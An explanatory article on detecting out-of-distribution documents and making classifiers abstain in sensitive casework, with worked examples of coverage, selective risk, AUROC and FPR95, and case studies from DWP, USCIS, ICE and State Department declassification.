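# Detecting documents a classifier was not trained on, and making it abstain, in sensitive casework

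## Why a classifier labels documents it has never seen, and what abstaining means

A document classifier is a program that assigns a letter, form or scanned page one label from a fixed list. Public bodies use classifiers to sort incoming post, evidence and old records in benefit, immigration and declassification work. Most of these programs label every document they receive, including kinds that were not in the examples used to build them. Out-of-distribution detection is the field concerned with identifying such documents. A classifier abstains, or refuses, when it gives no label and sends the document to another process, usually review by a person.

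In casework, an organisation handles individual people's files and decides something about them, such as whether to pay a disability benefit. A classifier is a model that sorts or flags documents, and it is sensitive if a wrong label can seriously harm someone. The same software can be sensitive in one office and harmless in another, because the harm depends on what happens to a person when a document is mislabelled.

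A benefits office that receives 10,000 letters a day might scan them and use a classifier to send each one to one of five queues: new claim, change of circumstances, medical evidence, appeal, or payment query. Suppose about 2% of the letters, or 200 a day, are of types that were not in the training data and fit none of these labels. The classifier gives each of them one of the five labels anyway. A court summons forwarded by a claimant may go to the appeals queue, and a coroner's letter about a death may sit behind a stack of hospital reports. These wrong labels are silent failures, because no error message appears and nobody reviews them, and they are in addition to the classifier's mistakes on ordinary letters.

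### A fixed list of labels

To build a classifier, developers collect several thousand letters, people label each one correctly, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct label scores highest as often as possible. A text classifier uses the words, which optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts from scanned letters. A page-image classifier uses the pixels, so letterheads, stamps and layout can also affect the label. Some models use both words and pixels.

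The last step is usually the same in all of them. The model computes one number for each label, known as a logit, which is higher the better the document matches that label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into shares:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here K is the number of labels, z_i is the logit of label i and s_i is its share. The classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, adds up the results, and divides each result by the total. The shares are always positive and add up to 1. People tend to read them as the model's confidence. With five labels there is no sixth share for "none of these", so the five shares add up to 100% whatever the letter is.

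Suppose the court summons produces a logit of 5 for appeal (it mentions a hearing and a deadline), 1 for medical evidence, 0.5 each for new claim and payment query, and 0 for change of circumstances. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7, 1.6, 1.6 and 1, so appeal gets 95% of the total. If every logit were 6 lower, appeal's would be minus 1, but appeal would still get 95%, because every exponential would shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level, which could have been one sign that the document matched every label poorly.

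Each label gets 20% only when all five logits are equal, which is rare. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential, which turns a small difference between logits into a large difference between shares. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top share of 91%. Training also favors uneven shares, because every training example rewards a share near 100% for one of the labels.

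Classifiers give confident labels to ordinary documents that fit none of their categories, as they do to noise. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited the standard public benchmark for document classification, 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories from litigation against American tobacco companies. They also took classifiers trained on the benchmark and tested them on 2,915 pages that fit none of its categories, among them court filings, sheet music and schedules. Across nine models, the mean top share on these pages ran from 0.82 to 0.93, high enough that a clerk who saw a letter labelled "appeal" with such a score would have little reason to open it.

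Models that need no training on an office's own letters can have the same problem. Larson and Leach included four vision-language models, which compare a page image with written captions, and gave them the 16 category names to choose from. The softmax then turns the 16 similarity scores into shares that again add up to 1.

### Out-of-scope, shifted, or simply wrong

An out-of-distribution document is one unlike those in the training data, and the term covers two cases that call for opposite treatment.

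A document is out of scope if none of the labels applies to it. The summons and the coroner's letter are both out of scope, so the classifier should abstain on them, because any label would be wrong.

A shifted document has a correct label, but its source, period, layout or language differs from the training data. A doctor's letter in Polish is shifted if the training letters were all in English, and a photographed change-of-address form is shifted if the training set held only scans. Ideally the classifier labels both correctly. Abstaining is safer than mislabelling them, but it uses staff time and makes the sender wait.

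*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) provides separate test sets for the two cases, and the 2026 audit uses revised versions of them. The shifted set holds 1,002 pages from the benchmark's own categories, mostly recent files that never existed on paper, with no connection to tobacco. In the audit, AlexNet, an old image network, labelled 62% of them correctly with a mean top share of 0.88. RoBERTa, a text model, labelled 90% correctly with a mean top share of 0.99. Both were overconfident, AlexNet much more so. Accuracy also commonly falls on shifted text outside this benchmark, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023).

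The terminology can mislead anyone reading a supplier's documentation. Larson and Leach give "covariate shift" as the technical name for the shifted case and "semantic shift" for the out-of-scope case. Yang and colleagues define an out-of-distribution document as one whose vocabulary or language is outside that of the training data, which would include the Polish letter but not necessarily the summons. A supplier who claims that a product "handles out-of-distribution documents" could therefore mean that it labels Polish letters well or that it refuses summonses, and a product can do one without the other. Whether a document is out-of-scope also depends on how each label is defined. Larson and Leach point to a study that treated business cards as outside the benchmark's categories, although the benchmark's "resume" category contains them.

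Both cases differ from an ordinary mistake on a familiar document, such as when an appellant writes three pages about her illness and one line asking for a new decision, and the classifier labels the letter medical evidence. The office has received thousands of letters like it. The mistake happens because two labels overlap, so a method that looks only for unfamiliar documents would not catch it.

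### Refusal on ten letters

To refuse documents, a system needs a familiarity score and a threshold. The score is a number computed for each document, and it is higher when the document looks more like the training data. The system labels a document if its score is at or above the threshold and refuses it otherwise. The simplest score is the top softmax share. It has obvious faults, and many other scores exist, but it is enough to show how the measures work.

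Here are ten invented letters from the post room, in order of score.

| Letter | Kind | Label given | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital report on the usual form | familiar | medical evidence | yes | 0.99 |
| Standard claim form | familiar | new claim | yes | 0.98 |
| Court summons | out-of-scope | appeal | no | 0.95 |
| Notice of a new job | familiar | change of circumstances | yes | 0.94 |
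| Question about a missing payment | familiar | payment query | yes | 0.91 |
| Appeal that dwells on an illness | familiar | medical evidence | no | 0.88 |
| Photographed change-of-address form | shifted | change of circumstances | yes | 0.80 |
| Coroner's letter | out-of-scope | medical evidence | no | 0.72 |
| Doctor's letter in Polish | shifted | payment query | no | 0.61 |
| Misaddressed school report | out-of-scope | new claim | no | 0.45 |

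Without a threshold, the classifier labels all ten letters and gets five wrong. With a threshold of 0.85, it labels six and refuses four. Coverage is the share of documents the classifier labels, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Selective risk is the error rate among the documents it labels. Two of the six are wrong, the summons and the long appeal, so selective risk is 33%. Of the four letters it refused, it would have labeled three incorrectly and one correctly, the photographed form.

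At a threshold of 0.96, selective risk is zero, but coverage is only 20% and staff must sort the other eight letters by hand. At 0.60, selective risk is 44% and coverage is 90%. Choosing a threshold means trading coverage against selective risk, so a supplier's error rate is incomplete without the coverage at which it holds.

The trade-off between coverage and selective risk depends on how the score ranks the letters. A perfect score would rank the five correctly labelled letters highest, so at 60% coverage only one error would get through, a selective risk of 17% instead of the 33% in the table. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this shortfall the selective classification gap. They show that rescaling the scores to better match the actual chance of being correct does little to close the gap if the ranking stays the same.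 The top softmax share is also useful because of its ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than correctly labelled familiar ones, so a threshold can help separate them even though a score of 91% on random noise makes no sense as a probability.

The two remaining measures depend only on how well the score separates in-scope documents from out-of-scope ones, not on the labels the classifier assigns. The seven familiar and shifted letters count as in-scope because one of the classifier's labels applies to each.

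AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-scope document scores higher than a random out-of-scope one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the seven in-scope letters in the table with each of the three out-of-scope documents gives 21 pairs. Two in-scope letters score above the summons, six above the coroner's letter and all seven above the school report. The in-scope letter therefore scores higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

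FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of out-of-scope documents accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope documents. "Positive" here means "accepted as in-scope", so a false positive is an out-of-scope document that the detector missed. With only seven in-scope letters, accepting at least 95% means accepting all seven, which puts the threshold at 0.61, the score of the Polish letter. That threshold also accepts two of the three out-of-scope documents, the summons and the coroner's letter, so FPR95 is 67%.

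Both figures describe the same ten letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel call an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 "fair", on a rough scale they describe as debatable. Few managers would call a filter fair if it let through two out of three summonses and coroner's letters. Leaving shifted documents, such as the Polish letter, out of the test also makes the detector look better than it is. Without that letter, the threshold can rise to 0.80, FPR95 drops to 33%, and AUROC rises to 0.78, with no change to the model.

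Both measures also leave out how rare out-of-scope documents are. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 50% in the full post room. At that threshold, the system refuses 5% of the 9,800 in-scope letters, which is 490, and 100 of the 200 out-of-scope ones. Staff receive 590 refused letters a day, and about five in six of them belonged in one of the five queues. The other 100 out-of-scope letters go into those queues unnoticed.

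### Where the two approaches come from

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer dates back at least to Chow (1957), who treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a later article, credits Chow's 1970 paper with the form of this "reject option" in which the system refuses when the penalty for refusing is lower than the expected penalty for error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to modern networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, but objected that in many applications these penalties cannot be sensibly quantified. In their version, the user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method looks for the threshold that stays within that rate while answering as many cases as possible.

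Out-of-distribution detection is much younger. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name and with a practical way to test it, which is to reuse existing datasets as the unfamiliar material. In an experiment close to document sorting, they trained a small classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts, then gave it posts on the other five. The top softmax share separated correct labels from ordinary mistakes with an AUROC of 0.89, but familiar from unfamiliar subjects with only 0.75. On Reuters news stories, with 40 subjects in training and 12 held back, the AUROC was 0.91 for mistakes and 0.95 for unfamiliar subjects. These classifiers were tiny by current standards, and the exact values matter little now. Still, a score that catches one kind of error well may be mediocre at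 the other, so a buyer cannot infer one figure from the other.

The two traditions also score refusals differently. If a detector is meant to flag anything unlike the training data, refusing the photographed change-of-address form is a success. In selective classification, the same refusal counts as lost coverage, because the label was right. Selective classification's scoring suits a post room better, since the office cares whether the letter reached the correct queue. But in Geifman and El-Yaniv's formal definition, every document has a true label from the list, and the documents used to choose the threshold come from the same source as those that arrive later. The summons has no true label on the list, and the Polish letter comes from a source that the training data did not cover. An office can still use coverage and selective risk as its main measures, as long as it counts every accepted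 out-of-scope document as an error and includes both out-of-scope and shifted documents in the test.

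## What silent errors cost in casework

In the invented post room, about 100 out-of-scope letters a day get past the detector and join the ordinary queues. The harm from each one depends on who works through that queue, how soon they reach the letter, and whether they can tell it was misrouted. An assessor may find the coroner's letter among the medical evidence within a week, or it may stay there until after the office has written to the dead man about a missed appointment.

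### Why the mistakes stay hidden

When staff use a classifier to flag urgent letters, they can catch a routine letter flagged by mistake because someone soon reads it. They get no alert when the classifier misses an urgent one. That letter waits with the rest, and whoever finally opens it has no sign that it should have come sooner.

Precision is the share of flagged documents that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of documents needing a flag that got one. Suppose the software flags 100 of the day's 10,000 letters and staff find that 40 of them are urgent, so precision is 40%. Recall is 100% if the other 9,900 letters contain no urgent ones, but only 40% if they contain 60. The office's records look the same in both cases. Somebody has to read unflagged letters to tell the difference, and a random sample of 500 would contain about three of the 60.

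A classifier's errors also come in batches, because it applies the same learned parameters to every document. When an agency redesigns a form, the classifier can send every copy of the new version to the same wrong queue, whereas different clerks would misfile different letters. If 300 copies arrive each day and the office takes three working weeks to notice that the complaints share a cause, 4,500 forms will have been misrouted. Overall accuracy would drop by at most three percentage points, which a manager could easily mistake for ordinary monthly variation.

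When a letter doesn't get the flag it needed, the sender is badly placed to report the error, because they can't see that the flag is missing. A late reply looks like a backlog, and a request to send a document again looks like lost post. People do notice when their money stops, and they can complain about it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, used to suspend payments automatically when a fraud-detection tool marked an account as suspicious. It dropped the policy after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to a senior official's remarks to MPs, reported by the British magazine Big Issue.

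### Letters with no handling rules

DWP has automatic rules for routing its own forms. Staff call most of the remaining post "whitemail" because, as Anna Dent explains in *DWP AI*, letters from individuals tend to arrive in white envelopes. About 25,000 of these documents a day go through two linked tools, according to *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the department's November 2025 public record of the system. Because whitemail consists of documents that earlier automation could not place, it is where a summons or a coroner's letter would arrive.

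Software turns each scan into text and removes personal data. The Vulnerability Scanner then looks for signs that the writer may need urgent help, in eight categories including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse and financial hardship. References for flagged documents go on a daily list. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases to the staff who handle the claim or to specialist support. If the scanner finds nothing, Whitemail Insights gives the letter one of nine themes, such as change of address, which staff use to route it.

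When a letter is scanned and then classified, the classifier's label can hide a scanning error. Suppose a woman writes that she has left a violent partner and gives her new address. If the scanner misses the first half of her letter, the classifier will probably label it "change of address". That label fits the text that was scanned, so the letter goes into a routine queue and looks routine to the clerk who opens it.

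Both tools use a version of BART, a language model from Facebook AI, that predicts whether one statement follows from another. The software turns each label into a statement, roughly "this letter is about a change of address", and the model estimates how well the letter supports it. Developers can make the scores for all the labels add up to 1, as with the softmax in the previous section, or score each statement separately, in which case a summons could score low on all nine. DWP mentions confidence thresholds, which suggests that some letters fall below them, but it does not say what happens to those letters. It also does not list all nine themes, so one may be a catch-all.

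DWP publishes no accuracy figures for either tool. Its developers tested on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and made sure the model passed every test. They used the same material to adjust the thresholds and the wording of the labels, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. Even on a fresh test, 15 correct answers out of 15 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 18% on that theme (at the 95% confidence level), and real post is messier than synthetic letters. After launch, staff reviewed the outputs daily and adjusted the thresholds further. DWP reports that this improved precision. It lists recall as a testing measure but gives no result. If staff reviewed only flagged letters after launch, they could not have measured recall on real post.

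DWP states that it removes protected characteristics before analysis. Under UK equality law these include disability, which can cover a long-term mental illness, but the scanner is meant to detect mental health problems. The department does not explain how the software removes references to disability while keeping evidence of mental health problems, or what happens to a letter if redaction removes its most important sentence.

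DWP's main defence is that the tools supplement existing casework without replacing any of it. Staff still assess each document, and the outputs do not affect anyone's award. DWP introduced the system in 2023, according to the reply Dent received to a freedom of information request, so a letter that the scanner misses should get the treatment it would have had before then. That defence is fair as long as staff do not start to treat a letter's absence from the list as a sign that it can wait. On appeals, the department writes "N/A" because the output cannot change a benefit payment, but a slow response to a letter about suicide can cause harm without changing a payment.

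Dent asked whether the department was confident that the system found every vulnerable person. The reply to her earlier request described the model only as "pre-trained". DWP's later record names the model and the contractor, Accenture, but does not answer her question. It also lists the Government Internal Audit Agency and an external assessment among the reviews of the tools, and reports that no key risk emerged. The record does not include the auditors' methods or findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of them examined misclassified letters.

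### Messages that cannot wait

The department has published more about a simpler tool. People who receive Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people, write to their case managers through an online journal. A classifier reads all of these messages, around 2 million a month. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a record from October 2025, it flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. These appear in red on the case manager's dashboard.

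The tool searches each message for listed words and phrases, each of which has a weight. A method called logistic regression turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

Here x_j is 1 if phrase j occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, w_j is the weight of that phrase, and b is the starting value for a message with no matches. The classifier flags the message if p is above a threshold. Suppose b is −6, "evicted" has a weight of 4 and "tonight" has a weight of 2.5. "I am being evicted tonight" then totals 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. "Im being evickted tonite" matches neither phrase, so the total stays at −6 and the probability is 0.25%.

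The classifiers in the previous section gave unfamiliar documents a confident label because they had to pick one. This tool defaults to the routine label when the wording is unfamiliar, because words that are not on its list have no effect. Every message is either urgent or not, so none is strictly out of scope, and the misspelt one is a shifted document. DWP names non-standard spelling as a risk. Its developers also removed very infrequent words and phrases when they cleaned the data, which may have taken out some unusual descriptions of danger.

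DWP reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024. The low precision is tolerable here, because reading six or seven messages to find one person at risk takes little work. The misses are more serious. If one message in 1,000 were urgent (an assumption, since DWP does not publish the real share), there would be 2,000 urgent messages a month. The tool would flag about 1,600 of them, along with some 8,800 routine messages, and miss about 400.

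Even the 79.7% may be too high. The training data contained 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of 5,354,268 that counted as non-urgent. Specialist staff had labelled the urgent messages, but they had looked only at messages containing particular keywords. DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those keywords may therefore be counted as non-urgent. DWP does not say who labelled the 2024 messages, but if the labels are similar, missing such a message would not lower the tool's measured recall, and correctly flagging one would lower its measured precision.

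Case managers still read every message, flagged or not, and can add or remove flags themselves, PublicTechnology notes. A miss therefore delays the response, and flagging is faster than under the old manual process, which took more than 24 hours. But some people may now wait longer. Under the old process, a specialist would eventually have flagged an urgent message that contained a keyword. If the model now scores that message too low, it waits behind the red ones, most of which are routine. The case manager who opens it days later could add a flag to help retrain the model, but has little reason to once the emergency has passed.

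### Pages in an immigration file

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for green cards, work permits and citizenship. A file can contain hundreds of unlabelled pages, and an officer who needed the birth certificate used to scroll through them to find it. The agency's Evidence Classifier tags individual pages with "some of the highest-volume, highest-impact evidence types", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, a public list from its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). GovCIO Media & Research's *AI, Data Sharing Streamline Mission Delivery at DHS* quotes the department's technology chief as dating the tool to 2020. FedScoop's *Homeland Security updates AI inventory with multiple immigration-related use cases* reports that USCIS did not answer press questions when the entry appeared in the inventory.

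The inventory entry covers time savings but not accuracy. DHS estimates that the tool saved staff about 24 million page scrolls between September 2021 and May 2022, or 13,348 hours at two seconds a page. It also credits the tool with raising the share of cases decided within 30 days from about 30% to 58%, which benefits applicants who are waiting for permission to work. But each scroll saved is also a page that an officer did not glance at. Most of those glances would surely have found nothing useful, but an officer who jumps straight to a tagged birth certificate will not see a court record they might have noticed while scrolling.

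The tags cover only some types of evidence, so other pages presumably get no tag, although DHS does not say so. Leaving a page untagged resembles abstaining, except that nobody receives the page for review. It stays in the file, where it is harder to find than tagged pages. A wrong tag could do more damage. An officer who looks under "birth certificate" and finds nothing might conclude that the applicant never sent one and request a document that USCIS already has. The applicant would have no way of knowing why. People with unusual papers are probably the most exposed, because the developers chose the categories partly by volume.

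US policy on government AI did little to address silent errors. Under 2024 White House guidance, a system was "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. That definition appears in DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), which lists 29 uses of AI at USCIS. A page tag hardly fits the definition, because the officer decides on the basis of the documents and the tag affects only which of them the officer sees. Just Security criticised similar reasoning about a border tool, which DHS had classed as not rights-impacting because an agent reviews its output.

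Outsiders have few figures they can use to check any of this. Only 16% of contractor-built DHS systems came with performance information, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. FedScoop reported that a later revision of the inventory removed the risk-management details for one high-impact system, all of which had read "in-progress".

### Tools with a route for failures

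Both departments' records for other tools describe what happens to problem cases, so the format does not explain the gaps in the records above. DWP's child maintenance service gets back about 5,000 undeliverable letters a month, and software reads the address and reference number from each. According to DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing*, a person reviews the letter if the software cannot extract the address. This fallback covers only failures that the software can detect. If it reads flat 11 as flat 17, it has still extracted an address, and the letter may go through without review. DWP lists a wrong address as a risk but does not say how often it happens.

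USCIS has a fuller process for work permit photos. A tool checks each photo against 14 requirements, such as open eyes and a plain background, and online applicants learn at once if their photo fails. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the USCIS Electronic Immigration System* (2024), they can upload another or submit the first one anyway, and officers review the failures with the rest of the case. The department expected some valid photos to fail, such as those of people with religious headwear or facial paralysis, and provided an override for them. These photos are shifted in the same sense as the Polish doctor's letter. Refusal can do harm here too, because an applicant who has to attend an appointment for a new photo can wait an extra three weeks or more.

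Applicants see the photo tool's result, so they can correct a failed check or object to it. They can't do this with the Evidence Classifier because they don't see the tags it puts on a file.

### The word "officer"

In 2025, a labelling error at another DHS agency put recruits in the wrong training course. The department has confirmed part of this account. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. Recruits with police experience took a four-week online course. Everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course in person at a federal academy in Georgia, which covered immigration law and handling guns. An AI tool read the résumés to identify the experienced recruits.

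The tool reportedly picked out anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. Most new applicants were placed in the experienced group, many of them with no police background, and an unknown number went to field offices without the full course. This account comes from two unnamed law enforcement officials in NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026). They said ICE discovered the error in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring surge, and began reviewing new hires' résumés by hand.

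A DHS spokesperson called the episode a "technological snag" and told NBC News that it had affected about 200 hires, who then reported to the academy for full training. The spokesperson also said that nobody went on enforcement duty without appropriate training. The two officials thought the recruits had probably received further training at their field offices. DHS confirms that the error occurred, but the explanation involving the word "officer" comes only from the two officials. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026) both draw on the NBC report, so neither is a second source for that explanation.

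The officials could not say how many people had missed training, and it was unclear whether any of them had gone out on arrests before ICE recalled them. The AI Incident Database lists the developer as unknown. Futurism called the tool an "untested" large language model, but the NBC report does not describe the technology, and a simple keyword filter could have made the same mistake. It is also not public how ICE found the errors. They may have surfaced because each one concerned a new colleague, who could be asked about previous jobs, which is not possible with a misfiled letter.

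On the reported facts, this looks more like a shortcut than an out-of-distribution failure. A shortcut is a cue that often accompanies the right label without being the reason for it. A compliance officer's résumé was in scope, because the label "no police experience" applied to it. It may also have been shifted, meaning that it differed from the résumés the tool was tested on. Nobody outside ICE knows whether the developers tested the tool on applicants who were mostly police, but if they did, "officer" would have worked well as a cue until the surge brought in a wider mix of people.

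A familiarity score might well have missed the problem in either case. The word that misled the tool also makes a résumé look like a real police officer's, so the score could have been high. The share of each label might not have raised suspicion either. DHS says the vast majority of the new officers were experienced, so managers expected a large experienced group. To find the error, someone would have had to compare a sample of accepted résumés with the applicants' actual work histories. A later section covers this kind of audit.

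### Harms that remain suspicions

Claims about immigration decisions go well beyond this evidence. Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026), a law firm's alert to employers, links AI to a "measurable rise" in requests for evidence, denials and erroneous rejections. It says the Evidence Classifier determines which documents officers see first, but the DHS entry mentions only tagging. It also says the tool processed 24 million page scrolls, but that figure is the number of scrolls staff avoided. Biometric Update's *Unexplained USCIS requests suggest DHS using AI to flag visa applicants* likewise reports only a suspected link between automated tools and unexplained requests. Some immigration lawyers have filed freedom of information requests to find out whether internal memos or directives caused the increase.

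The suspicion is reasonable, because a mistagged page could produce this kind of request. But new policies, stricter instructions to officers or a different mix of applicants could also increase requests and denials, and a rise in the totals doesn't show which of these is the cause. USCIS could settle much of the question by sampling requests for evidence, counting how many were for a document already in the file, and checking how the tool had tagged that document. If wrong or missing tags were much more common in that group than in files where officers found everything, that would be good evidence of harm.

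### Who pays, and what can be undone

When an office decides whether to open records, as the State Department does in declassifying old documents, a wrong label can lead it to release something it should have protected or withhold something the public is entitled to read. A wrongful release tends to come to light because outsiders can read the document, but by then they may have copied it. Wrongful withholding is easier to reverse but much harder to discover, because the people who could object cannot see the record.

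Correcting a label also doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. ICE could send recruits back to the academy, but any work they had already done was done without that training. The table lists the two separately where they differ.

| Error | Typical case | Who bears it | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgency | A letter about self-harm or eviction waits with routine post | The claimant and anyone who depends on them | Staff can move the letter up at any time. Harm during the wait may be permanent. |
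| Misfiled evidence | An officer does not find a page that the applicant sent | The applicant, then the staff who handle the repeat request or appeal | Usually, if someone finds the page before a deadline or a final decision. A lost job or missed payment is harder to restore. |
| Wrongful release | A record that names an informant, or holds a private medical detail, becomes public | The people named in it, and sometimes national security | No. The office can withdraw its own copy but not other people's. |
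| Wrongful withholding | A harmless record stays closed | Researchers, journalists, and people who need the record for their own case | Yes, through a second review, but someone has to ask for it. An answer after a hearing may come too late. |

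## Fixing the scope and checking documents before classification

A classifier can mislabel only the documents it receives, so an office can prevent some silent errors without a detector by writing down which documents the model may label and checking each new document against that list.

### A scope statement for the post room

A scope statement lists the types, languages, periods, sources and file formats of the documents that a classifier may label. The invented benefits office could write its statement as a table.

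| | The model may label | Goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Document types | Letters and forms that fit one of the five labels | Court papers, notices of death, post meant for another organisation |
| Languages | English | Everything else, including letters in two languages |
| Periods | Letters received since the last redesign of the forms | Older correspondence, and forms newer than the last test |
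| Sources | Claimants, their representatives and their doctors | Bundles forwarded by other departments |
| File formats | PDF files from the office's own scanners | Photographs, email attachments, locked files |

Everything in the middle column should also appear in the training data and the test data. Photographed forms, for example, stay in the right-hand column until someone has tested how often the classifier mislabels them. The row on periods is easy to forget, but even the first copy of a redesigned form is a shifted document. If the scope statement mentions form versions, staff have a reason to run a new test before a redesign goes out.

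Each label also needs a written definition with borderline examples. The definition of an appeal could be a letter in which the sender asks the office to change a decision it has already made. A letter with three pages about an illness and one line asking for a new decision would then count as an appeal. A complaint about a delay would not, and neither would a court summons that mentions a hearing.

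The tobacco-litigation benchmark had no such definitions until Larson and Leach wrote them for its 16 categories. They looked through 1,000 documents from each category to find out what it contained before judging whether any document belonged there. Then they resolved the overlaps, two categories at a time. Scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" documents they reviewed and 3.8% of the "invoice" documents, so they assigned all cheques to "budget". They also needed rules for documents that fit two categories. For example, a handwritten letter counts as "handwritten", not "letter".

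An office can copy the procedure but should settle overlaps on different grounds. Larson and Leach were describing an existing collection, so it made sense to follow its conventions. In a post room, the label determines who works on a letter, so a letter that fits two labels should go to the team that can do the most with it, or to the one where a delay would do the most harm.

Written definitions don't remove all disagreement. Larson and Leach's annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 documents, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An office can run the same test before it trains a classifier. If two experienced clerks using the definitions keep disagreeing about a label, the classifier won't have consistent examples to learn from.

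### Why the State Department began with cables

The US State Department kept the scope of its declassification model unusually narrow. Under Executive Order 13526, a classified record of permanent historical value loses its classification after 25 years unless a reviewer finds grounds to exempt it. Each year, the department's reviewers go through more than 100,000 diplomatic cables, which are official messages between Washington and its embassies and consulates. That number will exceed 650,000 by 2030, according to Jeffery Charlston, the head of the review program, in the historians' magazine Perspectives on History (2023).

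Charlston gave several reasons for starting with cables. Their format had stayed fairly consistent over the years, whereas email and its attachments are much less structured. Cables were digital from the start, so nobody had to scan them. Reviewers had already made decisions on several years of cables, which gave the data scientists labelled examples. Choosing cables therefore removed most of the differences in layout, file format and text quality that make a document unfamiliar, leaving differences in subject.

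Stein (2023), the official responsible for the department's records, reproduced the project's charter in *Using Machine Learning for Document Reviews and Searches*. The charter listed electronic records as in scope if they were classified Confidential or Secret and were 25 years old in 2022, and it listed paper records as out of scope. Electronic records classified Top Secret are on neither list. The omission probably did no harm in a pilot that used only cables marked Confidential or Secret, but a scope statement should specify what happens to all other records.

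The pilot ran from October 2022 to January 2023. Data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed. The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 meant the cable resembled ones reviewers had declassified, and a score near 1 meant it resembled ones they had exempted. In the 1997 test, the model marked cables that scored below 0.01 "declassify" and those that scored above 0.90 "exempt", and left the rest to people.

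This score does not show whether a cable is unlike those the classifier was trained on. A cable about something new might get a middling score and go to a reviewer. It might also score 0.005 because it contains none of the words that reviewers had learned to protect, much as the benefits department's message classifier classed a misspelt plea for help as routine. The narrow scope makes such cables rarer.

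### What 97–99% agreement measures

In a 2023 report that Stein quotes, the department reported 97–99% agreement between the model and human reviewers. Its chief data scientist told Government Executive (2023) that the figure for the 1997 pilot was "around 96%". Stein's slides contain the underlying counts for 78,023 cables.

| Model's decision | Cables | Reviewers had decided the same | Reviewers had decided otherwise |
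|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Exempt | 883 | 719 | 164 |
| No decision | 28,433 | – | – |

The model matched the reviewers on 98.97% of the 49,590 cables it decided, which is a selective risk of about 1% at 64% coverage. That is less impressive than it sounds, because reviewers had exempted only 3.47% of the test set. A rule that declassified everything would have matched them on 96.53% of all the cables and 97.9% of those the model decided. On the cables it decided, the model made 510 errors where the rule would have made 1,065, a useful reduction of about half.

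The 346 cables in the top row matter most, because reviewers had wanted to keep them closed. Of the about 2,700 exempt cables in the test set, the model marked 719 as exempt, left about 1,640 to people and marked these 346, or about one in eight, for release. Nobody released anything because of this test, but a live system with the same error rate would depend on later checks to catch such cables.

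Agreement with reviewers is also a reliable measure only when the reviewers' own decisions are sound. In one quality check the following year, people agreed with only 58.1% of the model's exemptions, when the department's data scientists had expected 85%. Their poster, *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), traces the gap to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and reports that reminding them of the policy resolved it. The poster does not give the agreement rate after that correction.

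### Each year brings different cables

The 1998 cables were the first that the department reviewed with the model's help. That year, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, so the cables would have covered events that cables from 1995 could not.

Perspectives on History also notes that national security concerns in 2023 differed from those at the time of the earlier reviews. Larson and Leach call it "concept shift" when the correct label changes for the same kind of document. If an old border dispute flares up again, a 1998 cable about it may need protection even though reviewers released a nearly identical one from 1996. No test of the document's text or format can detect this, because nothing in the document has changed. Someone has to notice the change in the world or the policy and relabel examples.

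The model's first run on the 121,536 cables from 1998 marked 72,891 for declassification and 1,427 for exemption, and left 47,218 undecided. Reviewers checked all the exemptions and a random sample of the rest. Stehle and colleagues then retrained the model with the reviewers' decisions, and the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%. (Charlston's account has an earlier round of retraining as well, on a sample from 1998 that staff reviewed by hand before the first run.)

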